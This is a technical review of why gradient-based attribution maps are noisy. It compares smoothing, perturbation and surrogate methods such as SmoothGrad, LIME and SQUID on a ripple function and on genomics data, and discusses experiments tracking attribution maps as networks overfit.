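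Even with exact data, Sobolev training, which fits slopes as well as outputs, sometimes made predicted slopes at new inputs less accurate than training on outputs alone. This happened in networks slightly larger than the usual threshold. Each slope measurement acts like an extra training example, which moves the threshold and the error peak to a larger network size. Correct slopes at the training inputs therefore don't guarantee correct slopes elsewhere.

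The close link between the two errors depends partly on the choice of inputs. If every direction has variance 1, all the factors $\lambda_j$ are 1, so a linear model's squared gradient error equals its excess prediction error. No direction is weak enough for large wrong weights to have little effect on predictions. The regression example has 10,000 weak directions, and its squared gradient error is about 5,000 times its excess prediction error. In this respect, images near a ten-dimensional surface in 1,024 dimensions are more like the regression example than like the inputs of Fisher and colleagues.

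In the limit that Fisher and colleagues study, a network with a fixed first layer can learn only the linear part of the true function. Ordinary training also adjusts the first layer, which may shrink the network's response to irrelevant directions or use those directions to fit the noise. They leave this case to future work.

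## How perturbation, path and smoothing methods respond to a rough function

The ripple function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(300x)$ is also a simple test for methods that do not rely on a single gradient. Its slope ranges from −2 to 4, although the correct slope is 1. Most of these methods average the slope over some region, explicitly or in effect, and the region's size and shape determine how much of the ripple appears in the attribution map.

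### Finite steps and averaged gradients

Suppose a method changes the feature by a visible amount $h$, as occlusion does, and divides the change in output by $h$. The result is

$$\frac{f(x+h)-f(x)}{h} = 1 + \frac{0.01\left[\sin(300(x+h)) - \sin(300x)\right]}{h}.$$

The two sines differ by at most 2, so the error in the slope is at most $0.02/h$, which is 0.04 for $h = 0.5$. For $h = 0.001$, about a twentieth of a ripple, the error can still reach 2.99, almost as much as for the gradient itself. More generally, if a network's output is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct value at both points, the error is at most $2\varepsilon/h$, however rough the network is in between. But $\varepsilon$ may be large for a photograph with a grey square on it, because such an image may be unlike anything in the training data.

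SmoothGrad keeps the gradient but averages it over noisy copies of the input. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average slope is

$$1 + 3\,e^{-(300\sigma)^2/2}\cos(300x).$$

With $\sigma = 0.01$, the exponential is $e^{-4.5}$, or 0.011, so the largest slope error shrinks from 3 to about 0.03. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the copies stay within a small part of one ripple, and the error can still reach 2.9.

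The formula assumes infinitely many copies. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50. On the ripple function with $\sigma = 0.01$, an average over 50 copies typically differs from the true average by 0.3, ten times the error that would remain with infinitely many copies. Reducing the sampling error to 0.03 takes about 5,000 copies.

Smoothing also works only if positive and negative slopes can cancel. Averaging signed gradients gives exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the function, but averaging their absolute values does not. For the ripple function, averaging absolute slopes gives about 2, twice the correct value. A feature that affected the output only through the ripple would score 1.9 instead of nearly 0.

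### What integrated gradients averages

With a single feature and a baseline of 0, the integrated-gradients score is $f(x) - f(0)$, so it is always within 0.01 of the correct value. The ripple cancels because the straight path from the baseline to the input crosses many of its crests and troughs.

With two features, the path may miss them. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\sin(300(x_1 - x_2)),$$

where the correct output is $x_1$. Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), like two neighbouring pixels of equal brightness compared with a black image. The two features are equal everywhere on the path, so the sine term stays at zero while its slopes stay at 3 and −3. The scores come out as 4 and −3 when they should be 1 and 0. Their sum is 1, exactly the change in output, so the usual check that the scores add up doesn't reveal the error.

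If the second pixel is 0.95 instead of 1, the path crosses more than two full ripples and the scores improve to 1.13 and −0.12. The method therefore removes only the ripples that run along its path. Neighbouring pixels in photographs often have nearly equal brightness, so a path from a black image may well leave many ripples that run across it intact. SmoothGrad spreads its copies in every direction, and with $\sigma = 0.01$ it would reduce the two false slopes to less than 0.001. This may be one reason Smilkov and colleagues got more coherent maps when they applied SmoothGrad to integrated gradients.

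### Single-letter changes in DNA

In silico mutagenesis (ISM) has a fixed step size, because replacing one letter always moves the one-hot encoded input by $\sqrt{2}$. This step is usually large compared with fine ripples in the function, so ISM avoids the worst errors of the gradient. But each score is the difference between two predictions, so if each prediction is within 0.01 of the correct value, the score can still be wrong by up to 0.02.

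This error hardly matters for a letter in a strong motif that changes the output by 0.3, but for a letter in a weak binding site with a true effect of 0.02, the score could be anything from 0 to 0.04. Covering a larger area of an image can produce an effect well above the error, and so can replacing several DNA letters at once, though the score then belongs to the group rather than to a single letter. ISM subtracts the prediction for the original sequence from the predictions for all 600 variants of a 200-letter sequence, so an error in the original prediction shifts every score by the same amount.

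### Fitting a simple model to the outputs

LIME averages without computing any gradients. The weights $w$ of its linear model minimise

$$\sum_i \pi(z_i)\left[f(z_i) - w^\top z_i\right]^2 + \Omega(w).$$

Here the $z_i$ are the altered copies of the input, $\pi$ weights each copy by its closeness to the original, and the penalty $\Omega$ favours models with few features. A straight line cannot follow ripples much shorter than the region it covers, so the ripples mostly become fitting error.

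Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that a version of LIME gives the same map as SmoothGrad. Their continuous LIME makes its copies by adding Gaussian noise, weights them all equally and drops the penalty. For one feature and infinitely many copies $a$ with mean $x$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the slope of the fitted line is

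$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))}{\sigma^2} = \mathbb{E}\left[f'(a)\right].$$

The left side is the ordinary formula for a regression slope and uses only outputs. The right side is SmoothGrad. The two are equal by Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian variables, and this also holds with many features. *GLIME* (2023) rederives this result as a special case of a more general form of LIME. Standard LIME removes whole parts of the input instead of adding Gaussian noise, so the theorem does not cover it.

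The two methods differ when the number of copies is limited. On the ripple function, a line fitted to 50 outputs with $\sigma = 0.01$ typically has a slope error of 0.1, compared with 0.3 for SmoothGrad, because the line is fitted to outputs, where the ripple is tiny, while SmoothGrad averages gradients, where it is large. This advantage can disappear when there are many features, since an ordinary regression needs more copies than features. Agarwal and colleagues tested small, smooth networks on data sets with 2, 11 and 15 features. The two maps agreed closely after about 100 copies, and SmoothGrad settled faster.

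### SQUID, a surrogate model for DNA

Seitz and colleagues adapted this approach to genomics in 2024 with a method they call SQUID. It treats the network as if it were a laboratory experiment on mutated DNA and then analyses the results with a model designed for such experiments:

1. Make 100,000 variants of the sequence, changing each letter with a probability of 10%. A variant of a 200-letter sequence has about 20 changes.
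2. Run the network on every variant and record one number $y$ for each.
3. Give each possible letter at each position a weight, and add up the weights of the letters present in a variant. This additive map produces a hidden score $\phi$.
4. Convert $\phi$ into a predicted output $\hat y = g(\phi)$ with a flexible curve $g$, built from 50 S-shaped functions.
5. Describe how the network's actual outputs scatter around $\hat y$ with a noise model, whose width can depend on $\hat y$.

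SQUID fits the weights, the curve and the noise model together, and the weights are the attribution map. A network always gives the same output for the same sequence, so "noise" here means whatever the weights and the curve fail to explain. This includes both roughness and real interactions between letters.

SQUID includes the curve because the outputs of these networks level off. In a network that predicts whether DNA is open, almost any two changes within an AP-1 site brought the output close to its background level, so further changes had little effect. A linear model has to attribute this levelling off to individual letters. For one typical sequence, a linear surrogate explained 58% of the variation in the network's outputs and SQUID explained 86%. Without the curve, and with a noise model of constant width, SQUID becomes a form of LIME.

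ISM estimates the effect of a letter change from two predictions. In SQUID's library, each change occurs in about 3,300 variants, alongside many different changes elsewhere. If the network's fluctuations were independent across variants, averaging over 3,300 of them would make the error nearly 60 times smaller. SQUID needs 100,000 runs of the network per sequence, and Seitz and colleagues recommend it for close study of selected sequences rather than whole genomes.

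SQUID also averages over different inputs from SmoothGrad, although both methods move the sequence a similar Euclidean distance. Changing 20 letters moves a one-hot sequence by about 6.3. For the SmoothGrad maps they computed for comparison, Seitz and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every entry, which moves a 200-letter sequence by about 7.1. Each SQUID variant is a possible DNA sequence, but SmoothGrad's noisy copies contain fractional and negative values that were not in the network's training data.

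### Noise that is the same at every input

Averaging over inputs cannot remove a false slope that is the same everywhere, as in the earlier minimum-norm regression example. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds for both SmoothGrad and continuous LIME, since both return a linear function's weights, up to a common factor.

A signal that stays constant is not necessarily noise, though. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* (2025), computed an attribution map for each of 100,000 variants of a sequence, grouped similar maps and averaged each group. Motifs appeared in some groups but not others, while a diffuse background stayed nearly the same in all of them. At one human promoter, this background followed the density of G and C, which is known to affect how DNA is packed.

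Networks trained on two different laboratory measurements of open DNA gave very similar backgrounds. The researchers therefore think the signal is biological, though they say its precise origin is unclear. Memorised measurement errors are an unlikely source, since the two measurements should not have the same errors. But the networks had the same design, which might have contributed to the similarity.

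### The dispute over smoothing

Smoothing makes maps look cleaner, but there is disagreement about whether it removes error or hides what the network really does. Part of the disagreement is about the size of the change that a map should describe. At $x = 0$, the ripple function has a gradient of 4, and SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.01$ gives 1.03. Each predicts the effect of one kind of change well and the other badly:

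| Increase in $x$ | Actual change in output | Predicted from the gradient | Predicted from SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 0.0010 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 0.52 |

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that this conflict is unavoidable. They treat eight common methods, including gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion and LIME, as ways of fitting a linear model to the network. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and whether they match outputs or slopes. They prove that if such a linear model is accurate in one neighbourhood of the input, there is always another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as that of the best linear model of the whole network.

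Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, make the case that smoothing removes error. They define the infidelity of a map $\Phi$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top \Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\right)^2\right],$$

where $I$ is a random change to the input. It measures how badly the map predicts the network's response to such changes. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad lowered the infidelity of the gradient from 4.12 to 1.84 and that of integrated gradients from 2.75 to 1.52. The smoothed maps also changed less between similar inputs. Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing lowers infidelity under certain conditions, which are easier to meet when the map fluctuates more than the network's output does. Too much smoothing raises infidelity again.

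In that experiment, Yeh and colleagues made large changes to the input, replacing the image with a noisy blank one. They also prove that, under the same definition, the raw gradient is the best possible map for a vanishingly small change to one pixel. The benefit was smaller on colour photographs, where they multiplied the maps by the input and covered square patches. Infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 on CIFAR-10 and only from 0.25 to 0.24 on ImageNet.

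Lower infidelity did not make the smoothed maps noticeably more useful to people. Yeh and colleagues trained two networks on captioned pictures of birds and frogs. One network relied on the picture and the other on the caption, and 16 people had to identify from the maps which network used which. They were right 47% of the time with gradients and 50% with SmoothGrad, no better than guessing. With a map designed to minimise infidelity for this task, they were right 88% of the time. Each percentage comes from only 32 answers, but 88% is too far above the other two to be chance.

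Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that a smoothed map explains a different function from the one the network computes. SmoothGrad acts as a low-pass filter, which suppresses rapid variation and keeps slow variation. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the network's gradient and the smoothed function's gradient, summed over the data. Because they consider this gap hard to measure directly, they instead compute each map's average spatial frequency, a measure of how fine-grained it is, and take the difference from the raw gradient's value.

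How much smoothing alters a map depends heavily on the network. In a ReLU network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the average frequency was 0.390 for the raw gradient and 0.286 for SmoothGrad, a gap of 0.104. Integrated gradients had a gap of only 0.007. SmoothGrad's gap was only 0.017 in a residual network and 0.001 in a vision transformer, both standard networks trained on ImageNet.

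These figures measure how much of the speckle smoothing removes, but not whether the speckle was worth keeping. The raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so any gap counts as a loss of faithfulness, even if the smoothed map better predicts the network's response to visible changes. The substitute measure can also miss large differences, because two maps with equally fine speckle in different places have a gap of zero.

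The argument of Mehrpanah and colleagues is stronger where the network's sharp behaviour reflects the task. Suppose the correct output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0.495 to 0.505, and the network has learned this exactly. At $x = 0.4$ the slope is 0, but SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives 2.4. At $x = 0.5$ it reduces a slope of 100 to 4. Smoothing treats this threshold just like a ripple, because it uses no information about which of them belongs to the task. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) argues that attribution scores should be stable only where the model is stable.

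Smilkov and colleagues chose the noise level by eye, settling on 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. They acknowledged that SmoothGrad might sharpen maps for reasons other than fluctuating gradients. It helped most for objects on a uniform background, which their explanation does not obviously predict. They suggested that random noise may affect some textures more than others.

### Planted genetic variants

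Testing whether smoothing removes errors about the world requires data in which the right answer is known, because comparing a map with the network cannot show this. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained networks to predict people's height from about half a million genetic variants, using data from roughly 300,000 UK Biobank participants. They added 400 artificial variants, each built to be weakly related to height, either alone or in combination with another. They ranked all variants by their average absolute score over the test participants and counted how many of the 400 came in the top 1%.

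| Method | Without SmoothGrad | With SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 58.5% | 58.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 40% | 61% |
| DeepLIFT | 40% | 61% |
| Gradient SHAP | 40.25% | 61% |

For the plain gradient, smoothing recovered one more variant out of 400. A second test estimated how many top-ranked variants were false. Here too, smoothing improved the other three methods but made practically no difference to the plain gradient. If fluctuating gradients had been the main source of false scores, smoothing should have improved the plain gradient as well.

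The large gains probably have more to do with the baseline. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient SHAP score the difference between a person's genotype and a baseline. Reynolds and Pan used the most common genotype as the baseline, so anyone with that genotype gets a score of zero for the variant, however strongly the network responds to it. Adding random noise to the genotype makes the difference nonzero, so the network's slope can contribute to that person's score. Nearly all of the improvement came from variants that have an effect when a person has at least one copy, or only when a person has two. Only 10% to 14% of people carried any given artificial variant of the first kind, which fits this explanation, although Reynolds and Pan did not test it.

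The experiment is weak evidence against the benign-overfitting explanation, because nothing suggests that these networks had overfitted much. Reynolds and Pan regularised them heavily and kept the parameters that did best on validation data. They also averaged the scores over about 33,000 people, so the result reveals little about any one person's map.

### Measured effects of mutations

Seitz and colleagues compared SQUID's maps with laboratory measurements. For 15 stretches of human DNA linked to disease, each 187 to 600 letters long, other researchers had measured how nearly every single-letter change affects gene activity. Seitz and colleagues used three existing networks, none of them trained on these measurements, and calculated the correlation between each map's scores and the measured effects. One of the networks was Enformer, a large model that predicts thousands of different genomic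 measurements. The mean correlations over the 15 stretches were:

| Network | Gradient | ISM | Linear surrogate | SQUID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer | 0.298 | 0.450 | 0.449 | 0.480 |
| Basenji-32 | 0.273 | 0.358 | 0.370 | 0.404 |
| ResidualBind-32 | 0.285 | 0.339 | 0.357 | 0.391 |

SQUID's advantage over every other method was statistically significant for all three networks. Its advantage over ISM is the most surprising. An ISM map consists of the network's own predictions for each mutation, so no map can represent those predictions more faithfully, yet SQUID was closer to the laboratory results.

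A map that is less faithful to the network can be more accurate about the true effects of mutations if the network's errors fluctuate from one sequence to the next. Suppose each prediction has a random error of about 0.01. ISM reproduces the difference between two predictions exactly, so its score typically misses a mutation's true effect by 0.014. A surrogate averages away most of the random error but introduces another error, say 0.005, because it also averages over sequences in which the mutation has a different effect. Its score then misses the true effect by only about 0.005 but differs by about 0.015 from the difference the network predicts. The surrogate is therefore better for choosing which mutation to test in the laboratory, and ISM is better for checking what the network would predict for a patient's mutation.

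But averaging alone doesn't explain SQUID's results. The linear surrogate averages over the same kind of mutated sequences, yet it did no better than ISM for Enformer and accounted for only about a quarter and a third of SQUID's improvement for the other two networks. The rest came with the curve and the more flexible noise model. The curve separates the effects of single letters from the levelling off of the output, which could improve a map even if the network were perfectly smooth. The larger gap between the gradient and ISM is just as ambiguous, since a smooth function that bends over the length of a letter change would also produce it. On the other hand, a linear surrogate is a poor fit for an output that levels off, and the resulting errors may have cancelled part of the benefit of averaging.

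## Experiments that track attribution maps while a network overfits

The laboratory comparison of SQUID with other methods used fully trained networks, so it could not separate overfitting from other sources of error. A more direct approach is to follow one network through training and compare its maps before and after it memorises the training data.

### One network, saved twice

In the same 2024 paper, Seitz and colleagues trained a small network to recognise DNA that binds GABPA, a human transcription factor. The positive examples were 200-letter sequences where a laboratory assay had found GABPA in a human cell line. The negative examples came from regions where the same cells' DNA was open but the assay had not found GABPA. They used 11,022 sequences for training, 1,574 for validation and 3,150 for testing. The network had three convolutional layers and used dropout, which switches off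 random units during training to limit overfitting.

They saved the network at epoch 11, when its area under the ROC curve on the validation set peaked, and again 200 epochs later. By then it classified the training sequences almost perfectly and its validation performance had levelled off. This is benign overfitting in the looser sense that Seitz and colleagues use.

They then drew 100 random test sequences and mapped each one with both versions of the network, using the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, DeepSHAP and SQUID, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions for many mutated variants. For each sequence and method they calculated the distance between the two maps,

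$$D = \|\Phi_{\text{late}}(x) - \Phi_{\text{early}}(x)\|.$$

SQUID's maps changed least, and its advantage over each of the other methods was statistically significant. Seitz and colleagues conclude that SQUID is more robust to benign overfitting and that its maps are less noisy in general.

Both versions of the network have the same architecture and training data, so differences in architecture or data can't explain why their maps differ. The maps are also of test sequences, so the experiment bears on the third premise of the benign-overfitting explanation, that the effects of memorising reach new inputs. The maps did change, but it is much less clear that memorising caused the change.

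### How the maps were scaled

The distances mean little unless the maps are on a common scale. If a network had only grown more confident, its gradients would be larger and its maps would seem to have changed a lot. The methods also use different units. SQUID's weights add up to a hidden score, which a curve then converts to a prediction, so doubling all the weights leaves the predictions unchanged if the curve stretches to match. Without rescaling, SQUID could have the smallest distances just because its weights are small.

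Seitz and colleagues describe a standardisation that solves both problems. At each position $l$ they subtract the mean score of the four letters, and then they divide the whole map by its overall spread:

$$v_{l,c} \;\to\; \frac{v_{l,c} - \bar v_l}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{4L}\sum_{l,c}\left(v_{l,c} - \bar v_l\right)^2.$$

Here $c$ is the letter and $L$ is the sequence length. They write that they standardised maps before comparing them. They do not list the GABPA distances among the analyses that used this formula, but they probably applied it there too.

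If so, the distances are easy to interpret. Every standardised map of 200 letters has a length of $\sqrt{800}$, or about 28, and the distance depends only on the correlation $r$ between the two maps:

$$D = 40\sqrt{1 - r}.$$

The distance is 0 between identical maps and 40 between unrelated ones. Seitz and colleagues plot the distances on a scale that ends at 30, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. This suggests that the early and late maps of most sequences still had a good deal in common, whichever method produced them.

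A drawback of standardising is that it scales weak maps up to the same magnitude as strong ones. The test set includes sequences without GABPA, whose maps may contain little besides small fluctuations. After standardising, these fluctuations carry as much weight as a strong motif does in another map. Reporting positive and negative sequences separately would show whether the fluctuations dominate the distances.

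Seitz and colleagues mapped the logit, the score that the network converts into a probability. The values in maps of the probability would have shrunk as the network became more confident, because at a probability of 0.999 the probability's slope is only about a thousandth of the logit's.

### Change and error

The distance measures how much a map changed, whereas attribution noise is error in the map. A distance of 14 could mean that the early map was perfect and the late one is off by 14, that the reverse is true, or that both are off by 10 in unrelated directions. In the 2023 preprint, Seitz and colleagues asked whether SQUID reduces the "noise" that benign overfitting causes. The published version replaces "noise" with "variation", which describes the measurement better, but its conclusion is still about noise.

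Maps can improve with training, so the early map is not a safe standard. In a number theory example from *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a small convolutional network classifies curves from a list of numbers, one for each prime. Its average saliency map for a class was unstructured after one epoch, but by epoch 7 it was concentrated on the small primes, where the classes differ most. Seitz and colleagues first saved the GABPA network after 11 epochs of training, and their experiment doesn't show whether its maps had finished improving by then.

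A small distance can also mean that a method is insensitive to real changes. A method that drew the standard GABPA motif on every sequence would have a distance of zero. SQUID is not that insensitive, since its maps agreed better than the others with the measured effects of mutations. But that comparison used other networks, and averaging over thousands of variants could hide some real changes along with the noise.

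Data with a known answer would settle this. Using synthetic sequences with planted motifs, like those of Majdandzic and colleagues, one could measure the errors of the early and late maps separately. The data could also be partly real, since Reynolds and Pan added artificial variants to real human genotypes for the same purpose.

### What else changes in 200 epochs

Seitz and colleagues trained on the same labels throughout, so their experiment gives no evidence that memorising wrong labels caused the change in the maps. Some of the GABPA labels are presumably wrong, because binding assays are imperfect, but nobody knows how many. The obvious control is to flip a fixed share of the training labels, train a second network in the same way, and see whether its maps get worse than the first network's.

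Combining this with planted motifs requires four maps of each sequence, one pair from before and after late training on clean labels and another pair from the same points with some labels wrong. Suppose the ratio of motif scores to background scores falls from 3.0 to 2.5 during late training on clean labels, and from 3.0 to 1.5 when 10% of the labels are wrong. Late training by itself then lowers the ratio by 0.5, and the wrong labels lower it by a further 1.0. If both ratios fell to 2.5, memorising wrong labels would not have contributed to the decline. The GABPA experiment has only one of these two pairs, and no ratio.

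Late training changes a network in several ways even if all the labels are correct. With batches of 64 sequences, the GABPA network had received about 1,900 weight updates when Seitz and colleagues first saved it and about 36,500 when they saved it again. Its scores had probably grown between the two saves. Standardising removes uniform growth, but some weights may have grown more than others, which changes a map's pattern as well as its size.

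The network may also have learned to use different real features. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes such a shift in image classifiers trained on adversarial examples. For much of training, the classifiers used some of the same features for different classes, such as wheels for both cars and trucks. This overlap gradually disappeared once the networks began to overfit. The overfitting was harmful and the training method unusual, but the result shows that late changes in attribution can reflect a change in which features a network uses. The plateau in the GABPA network's validation performance doesn't rule this out, because a gain from new binding features could have offset a loss from memorised mistakes.

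One could separate memorisation from the other effects of long training by training a network for 36,500 updates on synthetic sequences that never repeat, which would give it little opportunity to memorise any of them. If its maps changed as much as those of a network trained repeatedly on the same 11,022 sequences, memorisation would not be the main cause.

Some of the change in the maps is random. Each update depends on which sequences are in the batch and which units dropout has switched off, so a network's weights keep moving even when it has nothing left to learn. Comparing maps from two late versions, say from epochs 201 and 211, would show how much they drift in a short stretch of training. Maps could also be compared across networks trained from different starting weights, which Black and colleagues found can have very different saliency maps. SmoothGrad and SQUID add randomness of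 their own, because SmoothGrad uses noisy copies of a sequence and SQUID uses mutated variants. Running each method twice on the same network would show how much of the distance between maps comes from sampling.

The experiment covers one training run of one architecture on one protein. The significance test across the 100 sequences makes it unlikely that SQUID did best because of the sequences that Seitz and colleagues happened to draw, but another network might behave differently. Repeating the experiment with several starting weights, architectures and transcription factors would show whether it does. This should take modest compute and effort, since the network is small and Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues released their scripts and all intermediate and final results in *SQUID manuscript workflow with outputs*.

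### The gradient and the data manifold during training

Bordt and colleagues measured the gradient throughout training against a fixed reference. They used their artificial digit images, a data set called MNIST32. A decoder network produces each image from ten numbers, and its derivatives give the ten directions that span the tangent space there. If $P$ projects a vector onto that space, the share of an input gradient $E$ in the tangent space is

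$$s = \frac{\|P E\|}{\|E\|}.$$

The share $s$ is 1 if the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. A random vector's squared length is spread evenly over all 1,024 pixel directions. The tangent space has ten dimensions, so it contains about 10/1,024 of the squared length, and $s$ is about $\sqrt{10/1024} \approx 0.1$. Only a share well above 0.1 indicates a connection between the gradient and the data. Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same number leaves $s$ unchanged, so a uniform rise in confidence does not affect it.

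Before training, the share was at the random baseline. It rose rapidly in the first steps, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. It ended at an average of 0.31, still well above the baseline. Adversarial training prevented the decline. Bordt and colleagues trained the classifier several times from different random seeds, and the results varied only slightly.

MNIST32 has no label noise, so this result does not clearly support the benign-overfitting explanation, even though the network was very accurate while its gradient moved away from the data, as that explanation predicts. A second classifier assigned the labels, and it always gives the same image the same label. Bordt and colleagues also discarded many of the ambiguous images. They kept each image with a probability equal to the square of that classifier's confidence, so an image with a confidence of 0.5 had a 25%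 chance of staying in the data set, compared with 98% for an image with a confidence of 0.99.

Memorising random mistakes therefore cannot explain the decline. Fitting clean labels very closely seems to be enough to turn the gradient away from the data manifold. Overfitting may still explain the decline in the looser sense used by Majdandzic and colleagues, in which a network learns a more complex function than the task needs. But that explanation is no longer linked to the theorems about fitting noise, and removing wrong labels from a data set would not prevent the decline.

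The share can also fall in two ways. Suppose the part of the gradient in the tangent space has length 3 and the perpendicular part has length 9, which gives a share of 0.32. The share drops to 0.24 if the perpendicular part grows to 12 or if the tangent part shrinks to 2.2. In the first case, the map gains scores that have little to do with realistic changes to the digit. In the second, it loses some useful signal, and the speckle only looks stronger by comparison. Plotting the two lengths separately, corrected for the overall growth of the scores, would distinguish these cases.

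Maps with a lower share seem to look noisier. Bordt and colleagues showed 30 students pairs of maps of the same digit and asked which was more structured. In 600 comparisons, the students chose the map with the larger share 315 times and the other one 143 times, and otherwise rated the two as similar. The average shares were 0.38 and 0.32, so a fairly small difference was visible. However, the maps in a pair often came from different attribution methods, which may differ in other visible ways.

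An attribution map can look structured without being correct. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, although it is unrelated to the network or the classification. Conversely, the classifier in their theorem has a correct saliency map even where its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold. The curve is therefore evidence that gradients change in a regular way as a network fits its labels, and weaker evidence that attribution noise increases.

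In another run they gave the images random labels, and the share still rose above the baseline. Random labels contain no information about the digits, so this part of the rise must come from the images. One likely reason is that training changes a network's first layer mainly along directions that occur in the training images. Some of the alignment in an ordinary network may therefore also be independent of the labels.

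The heights of the two curves are hard to compare because the training settings differed. For the random labels, Bordt and colleagues turned off dropout and trained for 3,000 epochs instead of 50, because the network could not easily have memorised them otherwise. They also kept the learning rate high for much longer. Training a network on the correct labels with the same settings would show how much of any difference comes from the labels.

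### Maps of a network trained on random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested attribution methods by shuffling the training labels of two sets of small grey images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They trained convolutional and fully connected networks until these fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They then compared the networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels, using the same test images. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially.

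If a method gives the same map for networks trained on true and shuffled labels, it cannot be explaining the relation between images and labels. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during backpropagation, still gave positive scores to most of the digit when the labels were shuffled. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, many scores changed sign but the outline of the digit remained. The background of these images is zero, so any map that multiplies by the input is blank there and shows the shape of the digit whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate one. For the same reason, it is risky to judge by eye whether maps get noisier during training.

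Like the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels, these networks memorised their shuffled training labels but did no better than guessing on test images, so their overfitting was not benign. Every high score in their maps is attribution noise, because the shuffled labels have no relation to the images. The test therefore provides little evidence about maps of accurate networks.

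A network trained on shuffled labels also differs from an ordinary network in two ways, because it has memorised arbitrary labels and lacks the general rule. The maps may differ mainly because the rule is missing. Adebayo and colleagues checked their similarity measures against random maps, which shows what scores to expect when maps have no similarity. To show how much of the change is due to the labels, they would also have needed a second network trained on the correct labels from different starting weights.

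The outcome of the random-label test may also depend on the images, especially when they show one bright object on an empty background. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found a similar dependence on the task in Adebayo and colleagues' companion test, which compares a trained network with one whose weights are random. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of that test when images contained several objects and only one determined the label.

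### Partly wrong labels

The most informative cases are those in which only some labels are wrong, where a network can memorise the mistakes and remain accurate. *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* (2019) includes some class activation maps for such cases. These maps combine the outputs of a network's last convolutional layer into a coarse heatmap for one class. When the network had memorised a training image's wrong label, the heatmap for the wrong class often covered a different region from the heatmap for the true class. In a picture of candles labelled "lobster", the lobster heatmap covered the whole lamp. In a picture of a bridge labelled "dock", the heatmap left out part of the bridge.

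These errors are coherent regions rather than speckle, possibly because class activation maps are too coarse to show single pixels. They also occur in maps of mislabelled training images, so they show how a network fits a particular wrong label, but not whether that label affects maps of new images.

In the same paper, the damage seems to occur mainly in the network's last block. When the researchers reused features from different layers for a new task, those from the last block were less useful after the network had memorised wrong labels. Features from earlier blocks were unaffected except when 80% of the labels were random. If the early layers stay sound, memorising would mainly change how a network combines sensible features. An input gradient passes through every layer, so it would still be wrong, but its errors might look more like misplaced emphasis than random speckle. Computing input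 gradients for the same networks could test this.

A brief search found no replication of the GABPA experiment, and no study from 2025 or 2026 that raised label noise in steps and compared the resulting maps with a known answer. Recent work does follow attribution through training for other purposes. For example, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) takes cases in which an early version of a seven-billion-parameter language model failed to follow instructions, and computes input attributions at twelve later checkpoints. As training corrected these failures, the parts of the prompt that influenced the answer shifted. An experiment on memorisation would have to separate real changes like these from noise.

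## Other causes of noisy maps and how they were isolated

An attribution map can be noisy even if the network has memorised nothing. Researchers have traced noise to input encoding, randomness in training, network architecture and the data, usually by changing one of these and checking whether the maps change. If one of these causes accounts for most of the noise in a map, cleaning the labels or stopping training early will do little to reduce that noise.

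### Gradients that leave the space of valid sequences

One-hot encoding represents each DNA letter as four numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. The four letters are the corners of a simplex, the flat, three-dimensional region of points whose four coordinates are at least 0 and add up to 1. Training and test sequences always lie on the simplex, so the network's behaviour off it affects neither the training loss nor the test accuracy. But the input gradient also includes the slope in the direction that leads off the simplex. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) identified this off-simplex gradient as a source of noise in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*.

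A small change to a network shows why training doesn't control this slope. A filter in the first layer adds up weighted inputs from a short window of the sequence and adds a constant, the bias. Suppose we add 5 to all four weights at one position in the window and subtract 5 from the bias. The filter's output stays the same for every valid sequence, because exactly one of the four inputs at that position is 1. But the slopes for the four letters all shift by the same amount.

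Removing the off-simplex part is simple. The vector $n = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$ has length 1 and points straight off the simplex. If $G$ contains the four slopes at one position and $\mu$ is their mean, the part of $G$ along $n$ is

$$(G \cdot n)\,n = \frac{G_A+G_C+G_G+G_T}{2}\cdot\tfrac12(1,1,1,1) = \mu\,(1,1,1,1).$$

The correction therefore subtracts the mean slope at each position.

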